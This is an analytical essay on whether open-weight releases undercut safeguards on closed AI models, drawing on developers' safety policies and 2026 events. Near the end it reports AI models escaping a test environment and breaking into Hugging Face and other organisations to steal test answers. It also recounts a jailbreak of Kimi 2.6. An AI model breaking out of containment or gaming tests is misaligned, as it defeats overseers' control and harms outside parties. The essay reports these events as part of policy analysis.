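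Some commentators thought the restrictions were pointless even before GLM-5.3 appeared. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued this in June, when GLM-5.2 was the leading open model. The test results didn't support him then, since GLM-5.2 at best matched models from February, but his argument became much stronger two months later.

Anthropic used the time to let defenders look for flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the patch, and publishing a patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox patches that were public but had not yet reached users into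 working exploits, for about $1,000 each. A lead of a few months therefore helps defenders less when software makers and their customers are slow to update.

### Who stays protected for longer

The 143 days apply to someone who can switch to the open model as soon as it appears. Many people can't, because neither GLM-5.3 nor its predecessor, GLM-5.2, is likely to run on an ordinary laptop. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors.

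Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year, so someone relying on their own computer may have to wait several months longer for the same capabilities than someone with a server.

Renting access removes most of that obstacle. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker, but a patient attacker could afford many more attempts with it. A hosting company can monitor its customers, however, so renting carries some of the risk of detection that a private copy avoids.

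The user's skill also matters, because someone has to set up the tools around the model, notice when it goes wrong and get it moving again. The longer delays for whole network attacks suggest that open models need more of this help than the best closed ones.

Would-be misusers who never switch to an open model can account for a large part of the harm that safeguards prevent. Suppose a closed model stays in use for 24 months, an open model matches it after 5, and a quarter of would-be misusers never switch. If the safeguards prevent a constant amount of harm per person each month, they prevent 5 months' worth of harm from the whole group before the match and 0.25 × 19, or 4.75 months' worth, afterwards. The second figure is probably too high, because people who can't manage to switch are also less likely to carry out a serious attack.

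### When protection ends early

A closed model's safeguards may fail before any open model catches up. If someone steals the model's weights and publishes them, its full capability becomes openly available that day. If a jailbreak works reliably, users can get closer to the model's full capability despite its safeguards, and the date of the next open release hardly matters. Another company may also release a similarly capable closed model with weak safeguards before an open one arrives.

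An attacker also may not need all of the closed model's capabilities. If a task becomes possible at the level of Opus 4.6, the relevant open model is GLM-5.2, and restrictions on Mythos Preview do not prevent the task. An open model can cross the dangerous threshold well before it matches the best closed model, so the date of that crossing is the useful one to track.

The published scores measure open models roughly as their developers released them. Fine-tuning and better tools, such as the browser that helped gpt-oss in biology, can raise those scores later, and the improvements may go unreported.

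### What the later record means for gpt-oss

OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that gpt-oss added little to the biological capability of open models, partly because strong Chinese rivals had appeared during its study. Epoch AI has since published general capability scores that fit that conclusion. It rates gpt-oss-120b at 140.8, about level with Kimi K2 and below DeepSeek R1-0528, at 142.2, and the July version of Qwen 3 Thinking, at 145.8. The uncertainty range for gpt-oss is wide, from 135 to 148, but nothing in these figures suggests that it surpassed the best open models already available.

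They can't settle the exception, which was troubleshooting in the laboratory. There the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat all three rivals, including the one that is 5 points ahead of it on the general index. For that skill, the cost of the release is best expressed as time:

**Time brought forward = date another open model would have reached the same level − date of the release**

Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December. Both had general scores about 5 points higher than gpt-oss's. If either could troubleshoot as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss, OpenAI made that ability available in an open model three or four months earlier than it otherwise would have been. Their general scores are weak evidence that they could, as the Qwen comparison shows.

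The finding that gpt-oss added little was therefore probably right, but it described a single release while open models were improving quickly. In OpenAI's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss could not complete even a simple simulated intrusion unaided. About a year later, GLM-5.3 completed some of Irregular's multistage attacks. The tests differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. It came from a series of releases, and each developer could have compared its model with the one before.

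## What the releases imply about the value of safeguards

For each of the 2025 releases, the table shows what the company tested, why it went ahead, and how it protected its closed models.

| Release | Version tested | Attacker assumed | Compared with | Reason for release | Safeguards on the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | As released, and after malicious fine-tuning | Skilled team with a seven-figure computing budget | Helpful-only o3 and three rival open models | Below High after fine-tuning; little added to open models | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5: refusals, monitoring, bans, vetted access |
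| Gemma 3 (Google) | As released | None specified | Other open models | "Low" weapons knowledge; negligible effect on overall risk | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: refusals, blocking systems, monitoring, bans |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | No hostile fine-tuning reported | Varied by scenario, including small groups with little skill | Existing tools, including AI models | Judged not to enable a cyber catastrophe; no biology scores published | Muse Spark, a year later: refusals, monitoring |
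| Grok 2.5 (xAI) | No published test | None published | None published | A year old, with a successor available | Grok 4: filters on biological and chemical requests |
| DeepSeek-R1 | As released, with and without a filter, after publication | Users with ready-made jailbreaks | Four models from other developers | None based on the misuse tests, which came later | The same model behind a filter |

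OpenAI is the only company in the table that published a test of its model after hostile fine-tuning. DeepSeek measured what its filter blocks, but on a model that anyone could already download. No company published a comparison of how much its open model and its guarded closed one actually help a misuser, which would be the best evidence of what the safeguards are worth.

### What the policies say about a rival's release

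The companies' written policies give some idea of how they think an open substitute affects the value of a safeguard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the most explicit. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if OpenAI first "rigorously" confirms that the rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

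When the framework came out, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and quoted OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements". The conditions in the next sentence of OpenAI's announcement make the clause much narrower but still leave room for judgement. If the rival has almost no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective, so the condition on overall risk is the one that matters. METR (2025) noted in a survey of developers' safety policies that there is no agreed way to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

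A rival's release could affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. When the company's advisory group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and the public evidence of how their developers protect them.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required the company to show, before deploying a model under ASL-3, that attackers were highly unlikely to consistently extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". If those tools include open models, each good open release makes this requirement easier to meet. According to a footnote, meeting it may be "difficult or impossible" once a developer releases the weights, because fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily. In effect, Anthropic doubted that anyone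 could safely release the weights of a model that needed this level of protection.

Anthropic had also reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post Holden Karnofsky wrote in a personal capacity. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 for roughly that reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the old version promised to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The company now sees a collective action problem, because if a careful developer pauses while the rest carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry.

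The filters on Claude are part of the plans that Anthropic expects to achieve "regardless of what any other company does". It intends to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons, so under its policy a rival's open release is no reason to loosen the filters.

Anthropic may still argue that a model adds little to the risk from other companies' systems. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on that argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds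 little to existing risk.

Anthropic says in an appendix that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their protection and delay its own models until it does. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

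Google DeepMind (2025) had similarly argued that one developer's measures to protect model weights from theft lose much of their social value if others don't adopt them. Google at first also warned that its use of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but later dropped that wording.

Meta's 2025 framework counted only "net new" outcomes, so a rival's open model could automatically stop a danger from counting. Meta's 2026 framework ended this by excluding other AI models from the baseline. OpenAI had excluded them a year earlier, although it credits Meta's 2025 framework as an influence on its criteria.

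These policies all allow that a substitute may change what a safeguard can achieve, but they differ on whether the company should respond by doing less.

### The formula with numbers

The earlier formula makes it possible to see when an open release costs a company's own safeguards something:

**Value of safeguards = H(C) − H(max(R, O))**

The scores in this example are invented. The closed model's full capability, C, is 60. The help a misuser can get from it despite its safeguards, R, is 45. The best open model's capability after hostile modification, O, is 50. The misuser therefore picks the open model, and the safeguards prevent H(60) − H(50). The company then publishes an open model that reaches 52 after modification. The closed model's safeguards now prevent H(60) − H(52), which is H(52) − H(50) less than before the release.

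The size of that loss depends on H, the harm that people can do at each level of capability. If every point adds one unit of harm, the safeguards prevented 10 units before the release and now prevent 8. If harm instead begins at 58 and rises by one unit per point from there, the safeguards prevent 2 units both before and after the release, because neither open model is capable enough to help people do any of that harm.

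If the safeguards let more through and R is 55, a misuser already gets more from the closed model than from either open one, so the release changes nothing, whatever the shape of H.

| R | O | Value if harm rises evenly | Value if harm begins at 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| 45 | 52 | 8 | 2 |
| 55 | 50 | 5 | 2 |
| 55 | 52 | 5 | 2 |

In the rows with R at 55, the company could truthfully report that its open model added no risk, but if harm rises evenly, that is only because its closed model was already letting more through. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with a helpful-only o3 has this problem, since it treats o3's safeguards as if they stopped nothing.

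Better filters also become less valuable as open models improve. If harm rises evenly, cutting R from 55 to 45 prevents 5 units of harm when O is 50, but only 3 when O is 52. If harm begins only at 58, the same cut prevents none, because 55 was already below that threshold.

The example also roughly illustrates what OpenAI's clause might permit. With O at 52, the company could let R rise from 45 to 52 without adding any harm in the formula, because misusers would use the open model anyway. But the formula understates the risk of loosening safeguards, because some misusers never switch to the open model, a looser system detects fewer of them, and others combine the two models. The clause also applies only if the rival's model is High or Critical, so if High begins at 58, a rival's release at 52 would not trigger it.

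### Safeguards that matter only above a threshold

One explanation for the 2025 releases is that the companies think severe harm begins at some level of capability. They could then publish a model safely below that level and still value the safeguards on a model above it.

OpenAI's record fits this best. It fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, judged the result to be below its High capability threshold, and put heavy safeguards on the two closed models that it treated as High. Its framework lists "releasing weights" among the changes that can make an earlier assessment outdated, so in principle a model can be safe enough to offer as a guarded service but not to release for download. Anthropic's footnote about the tests that open weights might never pass supports the same conclusion.

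Even OpenAI applies the idea only to catastrophes, and it says its safety measures also address many lesser harms. A model far below the High threshold can still help with fraud or harassment, and publishing its weights gives up whatever protection the safeguards would have provided against those harms.

The small gap between the models on either side of the threshold is harder to explain. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that it was, and gpt-oss scored fairly close to it on most biology tests. One would expect a company this unsure of where the danger starts to leave a wide margin below it, particularly for a model it can never withdraw. OpenAI's margin may have been adequate, since gpt-oss did worse than experts at troubleshooting, but outsiders can't tell how wide it was because the company has not published its criteria.

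OpenAI also gave a lot of attention to rival open models, which suggests that it did not want to rely only on its model being below the High threshold. This was a sensible precaution because nobody could reverse the release.

Google also released the weights of Gemma 3, which looked weak, and kept Deep Think closed after it had reached an alert threshold. These choices are consistent with a belief in thresholds. But Google did not publish a test of a hostile fine-tune, so they do not show that it had checked what such a fine-tune could do.

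A company that holds this view should not publish the weights of a model it rates High unless it has found safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Meta may provide a test, since it rated the first Muse Spark High in biology before safeguards and plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

### Safeguards that substitutes have made redundant

A more pessimistic explanation is that the companies think their safeguards achieve little because people who want to misuse a model can find the same help elsewhere. Most of them argued in some form that substitutes exist. Google expected Gemma 3 to have a negligible effect because strong open models were already available, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese models, and one criterion in Meta's framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

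These arguments concern a weaker model, though. In the invented example, a company can point out that 52 is barely more than 50, but that has no bearing on whether it should guard a model at 60. Google can consistently believe that Gemma 3 added nothing to what R1 offered and that Deep Think, which was far ahead of Gemma, needed protection.

The companies' later behaviour also counts against this explanation. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival had undermined them. Instead, it extended its layered protections to hacking and gave fuller access only to vetted defenders. Meta switched to a baseline that ignores rival AI models, which obliged it to add safeguards that its old framework might not have required. This evidence is not conclusive, because companies have legal and reputational reasons to keep safeguards they privately think useless. But those reasons better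 explain why a company would keep existing safeguards than why it would adopt a stricter test for when to add them.

Open models may have made some safeguards nearly redundant. Meta's Muse Spark did almost exactly as well as an unnamed open model on the company's tests of the bottlenecks in an attack. If those tests are a fair guide, Meta's safeguards keep little help with biology from anyone willing and able to use the open model. They may still stop people who never look for another model, and they let Meta detect persistent misuse. Safeguards on the leading closed models are less likely to be redundant, because open models have typically trailed those models by several months.

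This account is therefore plausible for particular closed models in 2026, but it poorly describes what OpenAI and Google thought they were doing in 2025.

### Commerce and national competition

The releases may also reveal nothing about how much the companies value safeguards, because the companies had other reasons to publish and have stated many of them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that OpenAI, Google and Meta signed in July of that year, is mostly about economic benefits. It argues that open weights spare start-ups and universities the cost of training a model, create competition among sellers of models, chips and cloud services, and keep customers from depending on one provider. It recommends efficient, specialised models for most work and "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems".

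A company could follow that advice by selling access to its strongest model and giving away a smaller one, as OpenAI and Google did in 2025. It could do this without any opinion about misuse. But the letter came a year after gpt-oss, so it is better evidence of the companies' position in 2026 than of their motives in 2025.

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that American companies can't compete with Chinese open models by offering only closed ones, since open models are often cheaper and many customers want to modify a model and keep their data on their own systems. He proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also suggests that the leading closed developers sell others the right to train open models on their outputs.

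Hedlin adds a safety argument, that the United States is best placed to develop open models with dangerous abilities removed. Publishing a safer model beside the most capable one does not reduce O in the formula, because misusers could still choose a more dangerous model from another developer. The proposal would reduce misuse only if other developers, including Chinese ones, adopted the safer methods for their new models. Hedlin expects some of this to happen, and compares it with the sharing of nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

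Commercial and safety motives are difficult to separate because both are usually reasons to keep the strongest model closed. Grok 2.5 is more informative because it had lost most of its commercial value. xAI released it when a successor was available, but apparently published no misuse test with it. Unlike a company selling exclusive access, DeepSeek published the model it was hosting, R1, but its published safety tests came too late to have guided that decision. Neither release shows how much the company thinks safeguards are worth.

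Meta's case is less clear. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own framework, though the framework did not commit it to publishing one. Meta described some tests in the model card, so it may have made a serious estimate in private.

A purely commercial explanation fits OpenAI least well of all the developers. It paid for hostile fine-tuning, invited outside criticism, and acted on half of the recommendations. It may well have had commercial reasons to release gpt-oss too, but that wouldn't make its estimate any less honest. The important question is whether a bad result would have stopped the release. OpenAI could have shown that it would by publishing, before the tests, the scores that would have made it cancel.

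### When small releases add up

Wallace and colleagues object to their own study that many small steps can add up to a large one, and this objection applies to all the arguments from substitutes. They think even small open models might reach High if progress continues at its recent pace.

The invented scores show how the argument can go wrong. Suppose nobody knows where severe harm begins, and every level between 50 and 60 is equally likely. Above that level, each point adds one unit of harm. The average harm that people could do with an open model at level O is then:

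**Expected harm = (O − 50)² / 20**

At the start, O is 50, R is 45 and C is 60, so the closed model's safeguards prevent 5 units of expected harm. Five developers then each publish a model 2 points better than the last.

| Release | O after the release | Units of protection lost | Share of the original 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 2 | 54 | 0.6 | 12% |
| 3 | 56 | 1.0 | 20% |
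| 4 | 58 | 1.4 | 28% |
| 5 | 60 | 1.8 | 36% |

Each developer can say that its release advanced open models by only 2 points. The first would be right to think that this did little damage. The fifth could make the same argument with equally good measurements, but its release would destroy more than a third of the original protection and leave the closed model's safeguards with no value under the formula.

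OpenAI responds by also judging absolute risk, against a baseline that rivals' releases do not change. This keeps OpenAI from taking the last step, but other developers still can. Özcan and colleagues observe that when one company considers a model too dangerous to open, another can release a similar one with minimal evaluation. OpenAI's clause on rivals then applies, and the company may reconsider what its own threshold requires.

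It is unclear how the clause would then apply to open-weight models. OpenAI would have to remain more protective than the rival, and for a downloadable model its protections would have to survive fine-tuning.

Developers can also reply that someone else would soon have published an equally capable model, so one release only brings the danger forward by a few months. This may be true for a single developer, but every developer can say it, including those whose releases make it true for the others. Anthropic's revised policy rests on similar reasoning about closed models, and it requires disclosure and senior approval when the company relies on that reasoning. These requirements make the reasoning visible but do not limit the total risk. Limiting it would require rules that cover all developers.

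A more optimistic reply is that gradual progress gives society time to notice problems. Özcan and colleagues doubt this, because without systematic tracking people may learn that a model was dangerous only after someone has misused it. The time is more useful if governments and companies use it to strengthen defences. Wallace and colleagues call for investment in society's resilience to biological and cyber threats, and for methods that prevent people from fine-tuning models for harmful tasks.

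Unlike a safeguard, resilience raises H, the level at which severe harm starts. If better defences moved H from 58 to 62, a model at 60 could not cause severe harm, whether open or closed. Total harm would fall, and the closed model's safeguards would have less of it to prevent.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The industry letter of 24 July 2026 followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that approached the performance of the best American ones at a much lower cost. According to Axios, the Trump administration had been considering actions including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models through distillation. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* points out that the letter does not mention China, although several companies that signed it use Chinese open models. Microsoft's copy of the letter lists more than 200 organisations.

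Microsoft and the other signatories argue against prohibition on three main grounds. First, defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Second, a large community of researchers can find weaknesses and develop protections. Third, closed models are not safe by default, because they can be stolen or misused, they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

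The signatories also prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is in tension with OpenAI's own policy. Under its framework, the company may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened, and it had put such safeguards on ChatGPT agent as a precaution.

Anthropic replied three days later (Willison, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control over their models. He also opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Anthropic argues that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

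Amodei disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and deliver. The Center for AI Safety takes the same view and adds that many people could die while a vaccine was being developed.

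Amodei has the better argument on biology. Responding to an outbreak requires factories, trials and distribution, and a model speeds up only part of that. The case is less clear in cybersecurity. Hugging Face's investigators needed open models in an emergency because closed ones refused to help, which supports the letter. But an open model has also turned public patches into working attacks before users could install the patches.

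A recent test of Kimi 2.6 bears on the claim that openness leads to better safeguards. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week on the model, got it to ignore its restrictions, and then got it to set up a second assistant with even fewer restrictions. Mindgard told the developer, Moonshot, but had not heard back. Outsiders found the weakness, as the letter predicts, but even if Moonshot fixed it, people could keep using the copies they had. The attack also worked by interfering with the model's instructions, so it may not have required access to the weights.

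Amodei's alternative is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He accepts that this would work only if China took part, and thinks China might do so because biological weapons threaten it too. He also supports tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation. He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer.

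Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services and hosting that open models need. The kind of testing Amodei proposes would at least replace some of the argument with measurements. It would also help with the accumulation problem if regulators set an absolute limit instead of comparing each model only with the last one.

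### Moving effort from misuse to alignment

If misusers can turn to open models, a company might do more good by moving people and money from misuse safeguards to alignment, the work of making a model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Open substitutes would reduce how much misuse the company's filters can prevent, but would not reduce the danger of its own most capable model acting against instructions.

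In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI models whose guardrails had been removed for testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Nobody had told them to do this. Anthropic then found that several of its own models had broken into three organisations during testing. Filtering users' requests would not have prevented these break-ins, and the availability of weaker open models made no difference to them.

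Many people in the industry are worried about this kind of failure. Four days after the open-weights letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, by Willison's count, signed another called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to the Center for AI Safety, they fear that AI systems doing AI research could improve too quickly for people to oversee. The letter is evidence of concern about control, but the signatories didn't ask companies to spend less on preventing misuse.

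The formula supports moving effort away from a closed model's filters when the best open model already gives misusers more help than the closed one does, because tightening the filters then prevents no harm. Companies have published very little that would show when this is the case.

Low estimates of the remaining risk don't show whether safeguards are valuable either. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, SecureBio judged in a review that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 substantially enabling a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons was "very low but not negligible", and that the risk with novel weapons was low but very uncertain. The risk could be low because the model adds little to an attacker's abilities or because Anthropic's safeguards work. Anthropic could safely spend less on safeguards only in the first case.

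The two kinds of work also overlap. OpenAI's framework treats a malicious user and a misaligned model as separate dangers but relies on monitoring against both. A system that detects a dangerous sequence of actions can be useful whether a user or the model started it. For a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires both protection against misuse before external deployment and protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

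Better alignment of closed models also would not solve the problem of open ones. Amodei includes serious alignment problems among the risks of powerful models, and even a well-aligned open model may not stay aligned, because whoever downloads it can retrain it.

There is a good case for a smaller change. A company could stop trying to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, as Anthropic has done, while keeping the monitoring that detects persistent misusers and reserving its strictest protections for abilities that no open model has yet. Meta AI refuses most questions in a test of practical knowledge about pathogens, while Kimi K2.5 answers about half of them correctly and refuses none. Making refusals like Meta AI's slightly stricter probably prevents little severe harm.

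Some of the money saved could go to alignment, and some to defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. Anthropic plans a little work on such defences. For models that could help experts create novel biological weapons, it intends to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response.
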